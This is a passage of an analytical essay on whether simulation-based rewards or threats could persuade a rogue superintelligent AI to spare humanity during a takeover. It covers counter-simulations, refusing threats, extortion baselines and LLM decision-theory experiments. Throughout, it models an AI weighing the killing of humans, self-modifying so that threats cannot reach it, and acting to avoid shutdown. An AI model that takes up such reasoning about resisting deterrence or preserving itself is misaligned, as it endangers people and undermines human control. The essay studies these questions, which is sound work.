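But sparing humans may require an AI to give up more than a planet. Its quickest way to expand might be to turn Earth into a factory for space probes, which would make the planet uninhabitable. Leaving people alive would then delay the AI, and galaxies keep moving out of reach as the universe expands. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that an AI would permanently lose access to about one five-billionth of the reachable universe for each year of delay. If rival aliens are expanding too, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one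 hundred-millionth per year.

That is far more than ten planets, but a civilisation with the resources of a universe could still afford it. If sparing people delays the AI by a year, and simulators offer it one ten-millionth of their resources, they are offering ten times the largest loss it could expect. This restores the ratio in the original example, so the AI should spare people if it thinks it has more than a 1/11 chance of being in a simulation. (It might also lose less. An AI that needed time to think before launching probes could build its factories on Mars in the meantime.)

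Offering planets is much less effective at preventing violence during the takeover itself. Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people killed, but an AI racing against rivals might accept the loss. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that it is in a simulation, and it values a real victory at a billion planets. It would then give up the entire ten-planet reward to improve its chance of winning by more than one in a hundred million. Nuclear war could easily improve its chances by more than that, so the reward would mainly discourage killing that doesn't help the AI win.

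Rewarding an AI also requires simulators to give it something it wants, while penalizing it may not. This is easy if the AI wants paperclips, or wants to fill space with rats on heroin, Matolcsi's example of a goal that people wouldn't value but could tolerate. But an AI trained on human data might have strong wishes about people or other sentient beings, and giving it ten planets could be an atrocity. Simulators would then have to find a substitute. An AI that loved fox-hunting might accept thirty planets of non-sentient robot foxes instead of ten planets of real ones. If no acceptable substitute existed, the AI would expect to gain nothing by cooperating and might destroy the Earth whether or not it thought it was in a simulation.

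### Counter-simulations

Lucius Bushnaq argued in the comments on Matolcsi's post that a rogue AI could also run simulations. After wiping out humanity, it could simulate many societies on the verge of building AI, in just enough detail to fool a young AI. A young AI that expected this would think it was probably in one of those simulations, where its later self wanted it to pursue its goals without regard for people.

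The rogue AI would have the advantage in such a contest if it usually won in reality. Suppose humans keep control in one world out of a thousand and run a million simulations there. If the AI runs 100,000 simulations in each of the other 999 worlds, its simulations outnumber the human ones by about a hundred to one. A young AI that can't tell them apart would put its chance of being in a human simulation at about 1%.

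But outnumbering the human simulations isn't enough to change the AI's decision. Let h, a and w be the weights the AI gives to being in a human simulation, in a simulation run by its later self, and in the real world. If the later self pays nothing, the AI spares people when

hR > wc,

where R is again the reward and c the cost of sparing them. The weight a doesn't appear, since nothing the AI does in those simulations gains or loses it anything. In the example, there are a million human simulations for every 999 real takeovers. At ten planets for each AI that complies, sparing people promises a total of ten million planets and costs only 999.

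The AI would therefore have to pay its copies to kill. If it pays K planets to each copy that does, the condition for sparing people becomes

hR > wc + aK.

This was Matolcsi's reply to Bushnaq. Running the simulations takes few resources, but the AI must also offer more than humans who would give up many planets to save the Earth. In the example, it would have to promise its copies about 10,000 planets in each real world to avoid leaving humans one planet. An AI that wanted resources for itself would be foolish to do that. A paperclip maximiser couldn't make a tempting offer, because its copies would know that the planets would become paperclips anyway.

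The objection is stronger for an AI that cares only about its own survival. After conquering the universe, it could simulate its early life many times and let every copy live forever, which might take very few resources. Matolcsi had thought of this strategy but did not know how to reason about it. Such an AI might refuse to hand over the universe to people, but Matolcsi still expects it to leave them the Earth, because it would give up almost nothing and would improve its chances if the simulators turned out to be human.

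Bushnaq doubted that such a contest would take place, because a good decision theory would make the number of simulations irrelevant. If Alice and Bob are dividing a chocolate pie, and both expect Alice to win a fight over it with probability 1 − p, they may settle on giving Bob a share roughly in proportion to p. Simulating Alice many times wouldn't make Bob's share any larger. Similarly, if humanity's share is enough to keep people alive for a year but not for a billion years, they get a year.

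Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed but thought that even a tiny share would be enough, estimating in the same discussion that one part in 100 million of expected resources should keep an AI from killing people. Greenblatt also guessed that species that evolved naturally, including aliens, end up controlling about half of all resources, and that many of them would give some up to rescue others or to insure themselves. They would then have to contribute one part in 50 million of what they own. If they controlled only a thousandth of all resources, they would have to contribute one part in 100,000, which it seems they could still spare. Greenblatt was predicting that they would contribute, not arguing that they should. Soares was more pessimistic and expected species to fail together too often for the survivors to contribute much.

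Matolcsi accepted that the number of simulations would make no difference to an ideal reasoner, but wanted to run many anyway because the first AI to take over might be a causal reasoner, which trade alone wouldn't persuade. Giving ten planets to each of a million copies takes no more planets than giving ten million to one copy, and it might persuade both kinds of AI.

### Other possible simulators

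Soares also asked why simulators would reward an AI for being kind to people in particular. Some copies of an AI may well exist in simulations, but whoever runs them might have any goals, or none. Matolcsi thinks the most likely simulators are Earth's successors, whether humans or AIs, and that humans have at least as much reason as AIs to simulate this moment. If so, the chance that the simulators are friendly to humans should be at least as high as the chance that humanity, rather than a rogue AI, ends up controlling the universe.

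Rewards for sparing people could fail to sway an AI if it imagined so many possible simulators that it gave up guessing what they wanted, or if it tried to please the most likely ones, who might not be friendly to people. However, simulators with unrelated interests don't affect the choice between sparing people and killing them. An AI that might earn a reward for building gold statues can build the statues and spare people too. Only simulators who would reward the AI for killing people offset the incentive to spare them, and it isn't obvious who would want to do that, apart from the AI's own later self.

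The AI would also need evidence that someone intended to reward it. Matolcsi wrote the post mainly to provide that evidence. An AI that finds the post in its own world learns that some humans want to run these simulations, so people in similar but more fortunate worlds probably want to as well. Simulators could strengthen the case by including some unusually disorganised civilisations, so that an AI that takes over from incompetent humans can't infer that humans everywhere would have failed. They could also make some simulated universes much smaller than the real one. An AI may then suspect that a far larger world lies outside its own, where even a tiny share would be worth having.

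Soares remained sceptical of the simulations but agreed that humans in other worlds could in principle reward an AI for sparing people. Later, while negotiating a bet with Matolcsi, he dropped another objection, that simulators would have to guess which of a vast number of possible AIs to imitate. They might not have to guess, because a powerful civilisation could watch for an alien species in its own territory that was about to lose control of its AI, hide from that AI, and reward it if it spared its creators. Matolcsi would also run ordinary simulations, because an AI might eventually discover that no friendly aliens were within its reach.

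## The case for ignoring threats

Matolcsi thinks it would be wrong to threaten an AI, and Soares thinks it would also be pointless, because a capable AI would ignore the threat. In the essay Matolcsi was answering, Soares has an imaginary opponent propose a scheme much like Nelson's. People build an AI that cares only about its own reward signal. In the few worlds where they survive, they run a huge number of copies of it and give no reward to any copy that tries to betray them. The AI should then conclude that it is almost certainly one of the copies, and hand over half the universe.

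Soares calls this a threat because people would be spending resources to harm the AI in the hope of changing its behaviour. If the AI yields to threats, people have a reason to run the copies, so they do, and the AI gets an average reward of, say, 0.5. If the AI instead has a refusal policy, meaning that it never changes its behaviour in response to threats, people who can predict this gain nothing by running the copies. There is then very probably only one AI, and it gets a reward of 1.

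A causal reasoner would take the number of copies as given, conclude that it was probably one of them, and yield. Soares has in mind an AI that follows logical decision theory.

### Who would punish an AI that never yields

The opponent objects that the refusing AI gets less reward if people run the copies anyway. Soares's answer depends on why people would run them.

People who make a threat because it might work have no reason to carry it out against an AI that will certainly refuse. To influence it, they would have to examine it, see that it never yields, and still spend resources on punishing it. Soares thinks that anyone who defends the threat by saying it might work has already lost, because they have admitted that they would drop it if they knew it wouldn't.

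People might also punish the AI whatever it did, perhaps because they had reasoned badly. Sparing humans wouldn't prevent that punishment, so the punishment gives the AI no reason to spare them. Nor do benefits it would receive whatever it did. Soares imagines Omicron, Omega's little sister, who offers the two boxes from Newcomb's problem but fills both without predicting anything. An agent that follows logical decision theory takes both. It takes one box in the original problem only because that box's contents depend on its choice.

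Retribution is harder to dismiss. Suppose people would punish every AI that killed its creators, and no AI that spared them, because they thought the killers deserved it, even if they knew the punishment would deter nobody. An AI could then avoid punishment by sparing people, so it would have a reason to yield. Soares grants that it might but doubts it, because yielding to sincere avengers would encourage other agents to become sincere avengers, or to rewrite their own minds and hide the traces. If evolved aliens are common, an AI that gave in to all of them could lose most of its universe. Soares calls this view of what other agents would do a fairly strong guess.

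### How much depends on the guess

The earlier model of rewards and penalties shows how much the guess matters. Suppose the AI assigns a weight of 0.2 to situations in which a simulator responds to it (q = 0.2). Sparing humans in the real world means giving up one planet (c = 1), and the reward and the penalty are each worth ten planets (R = L = 10). Let s be the chance that the simulator punishes an AI it knows will refuse.

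| The AI's policy | Average gain or loss in planets |
|---|---|
| Accept the reward and spare humans | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2 |
| Yield to the threat and spare humans | −0.8 × 1 = −0.8 |
| Refuse the threat and kill humans | −0.2 × 10 × s = −2s |

Refusing is better than yielding if 2s < 0.8, which means that s must be below 0.4. In general, the AI should refuse if

s < (1 − q)c / qL.

The earlier comparison, in which a reward and a penalty of the same size were equally effective, assumed that s = 1. If the simulators always punish, the AI loses two planets by refusing and only 0.8 by yielding, so the threat works.

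This leaves out the other threats that yielding would attract. If the AI would lose a further F planets to them, it should refuse whenever 2s < 0.8 + F. Since s can't be more than 1, refusing is the better policy whenever F is above 1.2, even if punishment is certain. Two more threateners who each extracted 0.8 planets would bring F to 1.6. Accepting a reward doesn't have this drawback, because an AI that other agents expect to accept good offers will mostly attract more good offers.

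Soares's conclusion therefore depends on two quantities that nobody has measured. One is s, how often simulators would punish an AI that they couldn't influence. Matolcsi's simulators never would. Alice, in Nelson's puzzle, announces her plan before the coin toss, so s is 1 if her friendly AI sticks to it. There are also practical reasons to punish an AI that refuses. One LessWrong reader pointed out that a state has an interest in punishing criminals it failed to deter, because this discourages others. Simulators who deal with many kinds of AI could reason similarly, although punishment would help them only if some of those AIs yield to threats.

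The other quantity, F, is how many more threats the AI would face if it yielded, and it matters more when the demand is small. In Nelson's puzzle, leaving people free reduces the AI's payoff from 1 to 0.999. If the AI thinks it is as likely to be in Alice's simulation as not, and s is the probability that people would punish a refuser, refusing gives it 1 − 0.5s on average. Leaving F aside, it should therefore refuse only if s is below 0.002, or 1 in 500. Few AIs could be that sure about strangers in another world, so the case for refusing such a small demand depends almost entirely on F. An AI could yield only to small demands, but it might then face a great many of them.

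Some agents might refuse because they care less about what happens in simulations. In the 2010 discussion of Nelson's proposal, one reader was willing to be tortured as a simulated copy so that the original could win in the real world, and was sure that the copies would agree. Another suggested modelling this attitude as a discount, where the agent multiplies what it gets in a simulation by 0.001 and adds that to what it gets in reality. At even odds of being in a simulation, this discount would be just enough to make Nelson's AI take everything, since that would be worth 0.5 to it and leaving people free would be worth 0.4999995. An agent that applies the discount can refuse without any theory about how others would respond to its policy. But Nelson's calculating AI counts simulated work in full and has no obvious reason to apply the discount.

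### An AI that can't understand threats

In May 2010, a LessWrong reader argued that Nelson's deterrence would fail because the AI could make itself impossible to threaten. Before looking at the outside world, it could rewrite itself so that it no longer understood such threats. The reader called this a Schellingian reason, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people can gain in a conflict by limiting their own options. Nelson's simulators had the advantage of announcing their policy first, but the AI would take that advantage away by committing itself first inside their simulation.

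Another reader answered that the simulators could intend to carry out the threat whether or not they expected the AI to modify itself. An AI that realised this might decide against the modification. A third worked out when the modification would pay for an AI that only wants to complete a calculation:

- Pg is the AI's probability of completing the calculation if it leaves the Earth alone.
- Pb is its probability of completing the calculation if it turns the Earth into computers. This is higher, partly because nobody is left to switch it off.
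- Pn is its probability of not being in a simulation.

An AI that modifies itself will turn the Earth into computers wherever it is. If it is in the real world, it succeeds with probability Pb. If it is in a simulation, the simulators stop it and it fails. Its overall chance of success is therefore Pb × Pn. An AI that leaves its mind as it was will spare the Earth and succeed with probability Pg. Modification pays if

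Pb × Pn > Pg.

If Pb is 0.999 and Pg is 0.99, the AI should modify itself only when Pn, the probability that it is in the real world, is above about 0.991. A 1% chance of being in a simulation is therefore enough to stop it. If people are likely to interfere and Pg is only 0.5, the AI should modify itself unless it thinks there is at least about a 50% chance that it is in a simulation. An AI that is certain it is in the real world sets Pn to 1 and always gains by modifying itself. The reader concluded that people shouldn't build an AI that rejects the possibility of being simulated.

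The formula assumes that simulators punish a modified AI every time, which Soares would dispute. If they do so only with probability s, the modified AI succeeds with probability Pb × [1 − s(1 − Pn)]. With a Pb of 0.999, a Pg of 0.99 and even odds of being in a simulation, the AI should modify itself if s is below about 1.8%. So it still has to guess what the simulators would do, and it has to guess before it has seen anything of the world, when it knows least about who might be simulating it.

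A crude modification could also make an AI miss good offers. An AI that can't understand the idea of a simulator who punishes it may not understand one who offers it ten planets either, and it would then lose the 1.2 planets that the offer was worth in the example above. Someone else who replied to the May 2010 comment agreed that deterrence must fail if every AI modifies itself to ignore threats from all agents, including irrational ones, and if any deterrent simulation counts as a threat, but saw no reason to believe either condition holds.

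An updateless AI should not need to damage its own understanding to ignore a threat. Mikhail Samin, who has defended logical decision theory's way of handling threats, argues that an agent's response to a threat need not depend on when it learns of the threat. The agent can fully understand the threat and still follow the best policy.

### Who gets to go first

If the AI can commit itself to refusing whatever the simulators do, the simulators can commit themselves to punishing whatever the AI does. With the same numbers as before, the possible outcomes are:

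| | Simulators punish any AI that kills | Simulators drop the threat if the AI would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| AI always refuses | Humans die and the AI loses 2 planets | Humans die and the AI loses nothing |
| AI yields | Humans live and the AI loses 0.8 | Humans live and the AI loses 0.8 |

If the AI is certain to refuse, the simulators do best to drop the threat, because punishing would only use up resources. If the simulators are certain to punish, the AI does best to yield. Both outcomes are stable, and each side prefers the one in which the other yields. The argument for refusing assumes that the AI's policy is fixed and the simulators adapt to it, but a simulator could equally fix its own policy and expect the AI to adapt.

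A critic made this objection to Samin's argument. A target wants a strategy that doesn't depend on what the threatener does, so that threatening becomes unprofitable. A threatener wants a strategy that doesn't depend on what the target does, so that refusing becomes unprofitable. On the face of it, they have the same decision to make, and being updateless doesn't entitle either of them to go first. If both commit, the humans die and the AI is punished as well. (What happens when many agents hurry to commit is a larger question.)

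The symmetry may not be perfect. The critic mentions that possible targets could cooperate with one another, which would favour refusal, but adds that other differences could favour the threateners. One such difference seems to be how much a threatener loses by punishing. A simulator that only has to shut down a program loses very little if its threat fails, so it can be stubborn. The AI loses 1.2 planets more by refusing a stubborn simulator than by yielding to it. But the AI may expect to face many threateners, which gives it a reason to refuse even if some threats are carried out. The critic is not convinced that any of this makes threats safe to neglect, and points out that much of the research at the Center on Long-Term Risk is about this problem.

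A threatener might also pretend that it can't respond to incentives. Another reader gave the example of a boulder rolling towards a car. The driver swerves because a policy of never swerving wouldn't make boulders any less likely to roll towards cars. Agents therefore have a reason to resemble boulders, and perhaps to avoid sophisticated decision theory altogether. Samin answers that an agent following logical decision theory would swerve to avoid a natural boulder but not one that somebody had set rolling to make it swerve.

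To ignore threats but still respond to natural hazards, the AI would have to tell the two apart. Human vengefulness is hard to classify. It resembles a natural hazard in that nobody designed it to influence AIs. But evolution may have favoured it because it deters people from doing harm, and simulators who wanted to influence an AI could decide to indulge it. The AI would have to judge the simulators' motives from another world.

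### Yielding some of the time

Samin recommends yielding to threats with a probability just low enough that the threatener doesn't gain from them, rather than refusing every threat. The method comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's fiction. Its simplest illustration is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. Suppose that an even split is fair but the proposer offers only $4. The second player should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer, who keeps $6 if the offer is accepted, then gets slightly less than $5 on average, which is worse than offering an even split. For an offer of $1, the probability should be slightly below 5/9. This discourages unfair offers just as rejecting them all would, but the players lose much less money.

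Samin applies the same method to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −100. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth 2 to each of them on average, and Samin takes this as the fair outcome. Now suppose that one driver commits to going straight. The other should swerve 97% of the time, which gives the committed driver

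0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85.

This is less than the fair 2, so the commitment was a mistake. Against an opponent who won't give way, the driver who swerves 97% of the time gets −3.97 on average, compared with −1 for always swerving and −100 for never swerving.

The method's advice about simulators depends heavily on what they could have had without a threat. Suppose, ignoring the weights of the different worlds, that the Earth is worth 1,000 planets to the simulators and that punishing the AI uses resources worth one. If their only alternative is to do nothing, they gain from making a threat as long as the AI yields more than about once in a thousand times. In Chicken, a 3% risk of a crash is enough to deter a driver from committing, because that driver also suffers in the crash. Simulators who need few resources to punish the AI lose little if a threat fails, so the AI has to refuse almost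 always to deter them.

But suppose the simulators could have secured the Earth's safety by trading ten planets, a fair exchange. That trade is worth 990 planets to them. If the AI yields to their threat 99% of the time, threatening is worth 989.99, slightly less than trading. An AI that is willing to trade can therefore yield to almost every threat of this kind and still give simulators a reason to offer a reward instead. The margin is so slim, though, that a small error in the AI's estimate of how much people value the Earth would make threatening the better option. Samin recommends that an agent refuse if it knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs. An AI trying to guess the values of simulators it can never meet might be in that position.

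The method also requires some idea of what is fair. Another reader worried that it could waste almost as much as refusing every time in complicated situations, where the two sides might disagree widely about fairness. It is also unclear whether logical decision theory recommends the method. When someone asked Samin for a formal version of the theory that would imply these outcomes, another participant recalled Yudkowsky saying that this was an open problem.

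### Would real AIs refuse?

The case for refusal assumes an AI that treats other agents' behaviour as depending on its own policy. Only some language models reason this way. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, and tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but stopped cooperating at higher levels.

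The models that cooperated mostly gave self-interested reasons, which fits Soares's view that such agents cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want. But Kundu and colleagues also found that Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores that were random noise. A model that accepts an unfounded claim of similarity may also accept an unfounded claim that someone has predicted its behavior.

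Caspar Oesterheld, who wrote most of the questions in DTBench according to Epoch AI, published a question set on the same kind of problem with several colleagues in 2024. They found that models better at working out what each decision theory recommends were also more inclined to agree with evidential decision theory. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported the same pattern in its own models, and found that agreement with evidential theory also rose when a model used more computation to answer. This would count against the refusal argument if the models really were evidential reasoners, since evidential reasoners pay the blackmailer in Yudkowsky and Soares's example.

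But they may be moving towards functional decision theory, which gives the same answer as evidential theory to most of the questions. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which its model Claude Mythos 5 explicitly considered what functional or related theories would recommend. In 90, the model concluded that functional and evidential theory agreed, and it always chose their shared answer. In the 12 where it concluded that they disagreed, it chose functional theory's answer ten times.

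One of those cases was XOR Blackmail. A perfect predictor knows whether a scandal is about to cost someone $150 million. The predictor sends a letter asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the recipient will pay, or if there is a scandal and the recipient won't. An evidential reasoner who receives the letter pays, because paying would be a sign that there is no scandal. Mythos 5 refused, reasoning that the payment couldn't affect whether there was a scandal and that people disposed to refuse get the letter only when there is a scandal, which is rare.

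This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mythos 5 recognised the problem, named the paper it came from and noted the expected answer. The problem also has little to do with resisting threats, since whoever sends the letter doesn't cause the scandal, and a causal reasoner would refuse to pay too. Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmailer would be a better test, because a causal reasoner would pay her, while one using functional decision theory would refuse.

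Members of the team behind the questions said in the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's safety report on an earlier model, that only a few questions separate evidential from updateless reasoning. The team was planning to add more so that it could measure updatelessness on its own. It also looked at the 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer. On 13 of them, functional theory gives the same answer as evidential theory, so a preference for functional theory can't explain the disagreement. Updatelessness makes a difference on only two.

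The trend also varies between companies. The correlation between skill at these questions and a tendency to reject causal answers is 0.97 among Anthropic's models but 0.55 among OpenAI's, and nobody knows why. A model's answer can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In one informal test, Anthropic's Fable model took both boxes in Newcomb's problem, then took only one when prompted to ignore what most philosophers think.

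Other experiments have put models under threat directly. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), where one AI agent tried to coerce another into approving its work, the agents that refused said in 77% of cases that the threat had no bearing on their assessment. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the person a model is acting for. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. The researchers aimed to train models to react the same way to a harmless substitute, such as the company threatening to burn its own money, so that nobody would get hurt if the threatener followed through.

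Before they could test this, Oesterheld and colleagues had to deal with two habits that complicated the experiment. Some models seemed inclined never to give in to any threat. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, and even strong models often did so as readily as they gave in to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that this comes from the models' training text, in which people who make odd threats usually have some reason to think they will work. The experiments used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, so newer models may behave differently. But neither habit looks like the result of reasoning about decision theory. A model that never gives in might simply have learned to respond to bullies that way, and it would ignore Alice whether or not she could predict its response. A model that pays to prevent a pineapple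 pizza would presumably give in to her too.

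## Where an offer ends and a threat begins

An AI can follow a policy of accepting offers and refusing threats only if it can tell them apart. This is easy when one person holds out money and another holds a gun. It is harder when simulators create an AI and promise it planets if it spares people, but only a server if it doesn't. The AI could see getting the planets as a reward for sparing people, or see not getting them as a punishment for killing people.

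### Armstrong's conditions for extortion

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes extortion as a short game. The extorter can leave things alone, which leads to the default outcome, or make a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists. If the victim resists, the extorter either carries out the threat or backs down. Armstrong counts this as extortion if four things are true:

- Surrender is the best outcome for the extorter. Otherwise there would be no point in making the threat.
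- Surrender is worse for the victim than the default, so the extorter is demanding a real sacrifice.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than backing down, and worse than the default. The extorter therefore has no reason to do it except to influence the victim.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the victim than the default. A victim who resists a determined extorter ends up worse off than if the extorter had never turned up.

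The last condition separates extortion from haggling. A buyer who threatens to walk away from a deal is making a kind of threat, but if the seller refuses to give in and the buyer leaves, the seller is no worse off than before the negotiation.

The earlier example, in which the AI puts a weight of 0.2 on being in a simulation, shows how the conditions work. Suppose again that the Earth is worth 1,000 planets to the simulators, that punishing the AI uses resources worth one planet, and that the reward is ten planets. For simplicity, the simulators' figures ignore the weights of the different worlds.

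| Outcome | Penalty: AI | Penalty: simulators | Reward: AI | Reward: simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulators propose nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI spares humans | −0.8 | 1,000 | +1.2 | 990 |
| AI kills humans; simulators punish it or withhold the reward | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| AI kills humans; simulators drop the penalty or pay anyway | 0 | 0 | +2 | −10 |

The penalty meets all four conditions, but the reward meets only the first, because the AI gains by accepting it, loses nothing by refusing it, and lets the simulators keep ten planets if it refuses.

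Armstrong's definition has nothing to do with fairness. People can extort fair treatment, and many boycotts during the civil rights movement would count as extortion on some views of the default. Calling the simulators' penalty extortion therefore doesn't settle whether they would be wrong to use it.

### Choosing the baseline

Three of the four conditions depend on a default, or baseline, and Armstrong thinks this is why extortion is so hard to identify in practice. During the Cuban missile crisis, Americans assumed a default of no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviet Union assumed that a country could station missiles with its allies, as the United States had done in Turkey, so each side could regard the other as the one making threats.

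Blackmail raises the same problem. A photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them back at a high price is a blackmailer. It is less clear what would have happened without the blackmail if the couple wandered into a picture of someone else and the photographer charges a fee to suppress it. It is even less clear if the photographer just happens to work where couples often meet in secret, because photographers who work elsewhere go out of business.

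Armstrong observes that norms often set the baseline, so extortion is most obvious when it also breaks a norm or betrays someone's trust. He adds that having an agreed baseline matters more than having exactly the right one, since people can adjust to it once they know it. Agents in different possible worlds would find it harder to settle on a baseline, because they have never met to agree on any norms.

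A commenter proposed a test that doesn't rely on norms. In extortion, the target does better if others know it is unwilling to respond, whereas in trade it does better if they know it is willing. The baseline is whatever the other side would have done if it thought no deal was possible. In the example above, if the simulators would drop their penalty against an AI known to refuse, that AI gets 0, while one that yields gets −0.8, so the penalty is extortion. An AI known to refuse also gets 0 when the simulators offer a reward, but one that accepts gets +1.2, so the reward is trade.

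Armstrong liked this way of defining the default but thought it could be difficult to evaluate honestly. The commenter had noted that extorters have a motive to mislead their targets about how badly things would have gone anyway. Another reader suggested asking whether the target would regret ever having met the other party. People regret meeting a protection racket, which has to be able to start fires, but not an insurer, who sells protection against fires that would happen anyway.

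Armstrong's conditions and the counterfactual test give different results for extorters who punish one target to warn others. In another discussion, Armstrong imagined a dominant retailer that refuses to pay a supplier $10.50, although finding a replacement will cost at least $11, and publicises the refusal so that other suppliers will lower their prices. The refusal costs the retailer money, which meets Armstrong's condition that a threat be costly to carry out. But a supplier known to be stubborn would still lose the retailer's business, so it would do better to be known as willing to give in, and the counterfactual test would class the retailer's demand as trade. Simulators could be equally stubborn. In the example above, if they punish known refusers more than 40% of the time, the AI does worse by refusing than by yielding. The test would then class their penalty as trade, which seems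 wrong. An AI that relied on this test would give in to the threateners most determined to carry out their threats.

### Threatening a copy that need not have existed

The baseline for telling an offer from a threat is especially unclear when one agent creates the other. Simulators who would punish an AI could compare its fate with never having existed, while the AI could compare it with being left alone.

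Matolcsi's terms for AIs that care mainly about survival, or about finishing some limited task, show why this matters. As set out in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, they ask for more than the planet-based offer does, because such an AI has little use for the rest of the universe:

- An AI that hands power to a successor aligned with humanity is certain to survive, or to finish its task. It may build in a safeguard that makes the successor protect it and leave it enough room.
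- An AI that keeps power but permanently spares people has a 50% chance. The simulators toss a coin and turn it off if it loses.
- An AI that harms people unnecessarily has at most a 25% chance.

The next table shows how a simulated AI that refuses to cooperate would fare under these terms, under the planet-based offer, and under the two penalties in Nelson's coin puzzle. It compares each result with three possible baselines.

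| What the refusing AI gets | If it would never have been simulated | If it would have been simulated and left alone | If it would have been simulated and paid regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server instead of ten planets | Slightly better off | Worse off if it values its simulated world | Worse off by almost ten planets |
| At most a 25% chance of survival | Better off | Worse off | Worse off |
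| Shutdown | No worse off | Worse off | Worse off |
| No further reward | No worse off, unless this is worse than not existing | Worse off | Worse off |

Even Nelson's penalties may do the AI no harm compared with never being simulated, but they plainly harm it compared with being left alone. Matolcsi's survival terms also harm it by the second comparison, because an AI that merely spared people would have been secure if left alone and now has only even odds of surviving.

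If the simulators would have given the AI the planets regardless, even withholding them makes the AI worse off. But this isn't extortion by Armstrong's definition, because the simulators get to keep the planets. Shutting down a copy may save resources too, so it might not count as extortion either. This seems too lenient, since a kidnapper who kills a hostage because it costs less money than sending them home is still an extorter.

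The right baseline seems to depend on why the simulators run the simulation, which the AI would have to guess. If they want only to influence AIs, they wouldn't simulate one they knew would never respond, so the baseline is never being simulated. If they were going to run the simulation anyway, perhaps to study history, the baseline is being simulated but left alone.

But even an AI that knows it would otherwise never have been simulated has to decide how to value not existing. In the coin puzzle from Nelson's 2007 blog posts, Alice simulates the AI that Bob would have built and shuts it off if it takes everything. Suppose the coin is fair. The AI could count only the worlds where it exists, or it could also count the worlds where it doesn't and assign them no reward.

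| | Counting only worlds where it exists | Counting non-existence as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Alice never simulates the AI | 1 | 0.5 |
| Alice simulates it and it leaves people free | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Alice simulates it and it takes everything | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first column, Alice's plan is a threat, because the AI would do best if she left it out of her plans and it loses half its reward if it defies her. In the second column, the same plan is an offer, because the AI nearly doubles its reward by leaving people free and loses nothing if it defies her.

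In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares follows the reasoning in the first column and compares the average reward per copy. An AI that added up its copies' rewards would instead prefer yielding, because it results in many copies, and would have no reason to object to people who created those copies.

Whether Matolcsi's survival terms are an offer or a threat also depends on how the AI counts non-existence. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be simulated or real and would certainly survive in the real world. If it refuses to cooperate and the simulators give it the full 25% chance of survival, its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 62.5%. An AI that counts non-existence as zero would have had only a 50% chance without the simulation, so it gains even if it refuses. Alice's arrangement gives a refuser no such gain. But an AI that counts only the worlds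 where it exists would have been certain to survive without the simulation, so it would still see Matolcsi's terms as a threat.

Cutting off an AI's reward is also hard to classify as a threat. In Nelson's puzzle, Alice's AI does this if the other AI does something whose effects it can't compute, and Nelson calls it a punishment. But if an AI's reward ranges from 0 to 1, receiving nothing may be no worse than not existing. If the range is −1 to 0, losing all reward presumably means getting −1, and even the best-treated copy gets only 0. Adding the same amount to every reward shouldn't change what the AI prefers among ordinary outcomes, but it does change whether being simulated can ever be a benefit.

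Matolcsi tries to avoid this problem by ensuring that every simulated AI gains from having existed. His main reason for not creating miserable AIs is moral, but he also suspects that an AI that was miserable by nature might regard the creation of miserable copies as a threat and refuse to cooperate. In the comments, one reader warned that trying to fool young superintelligences would probably provoke mature ones to retaliate. Matolcsi replied that he wasn't threatening the AIs, or even fooling them, since the deals were good by the AIs' own standards. This may satisfy an AI that compares its situation with never having been simulated, but an AI that would rather have been left alone could still object.

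### Is paying an AI a surrender?

People who reward an AI for sparing humans might be giving in to a threat. On the face of it, the arrangement resembles a ransom, because the AI has humans in its power, and other humans give up planets to stop it from killing them.

Whether an AI's offer to spare humans is a threat depends on why it would otherwise kill them. Readers of Yudkowsky's fiction have taken from it the idea that a threat means harming someone because they would mind. In one reader's example, a builder runs an interstellar highway through an inhabited planet. This isn't a threat if the builder chose the route because it is the fastest, however much the inhabitants object, but it is if the builder would have gone around the planet had they not cared about it.

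An AI that wants the Earth for its raw materials is like the first builder, because it would use the planet whether or not anyone was willing to pay. Humans die if they are known never to pay and do better if they are known to be willing, so this is trade by the counterfactual test. It also isn't extortion under Armstrong's conditions, because humans prefer paying to the default. As one commenter on Armstrong's definition put it, someone who will be hit anyway would like the option of paying to be hit less hard.

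Suppose that an AI has no use for the Earth, and that killing people would be slightly more trouble for it than leaving them alone. It threatens to kill them only because humans in other worlds would give up resources to prevent it. If those humans are known never to give in, the AI has nothing to gain from the threat and leaves people alone. Surrendering to this AI would give other AIs that can predict the surrender a reason to make the same threat.

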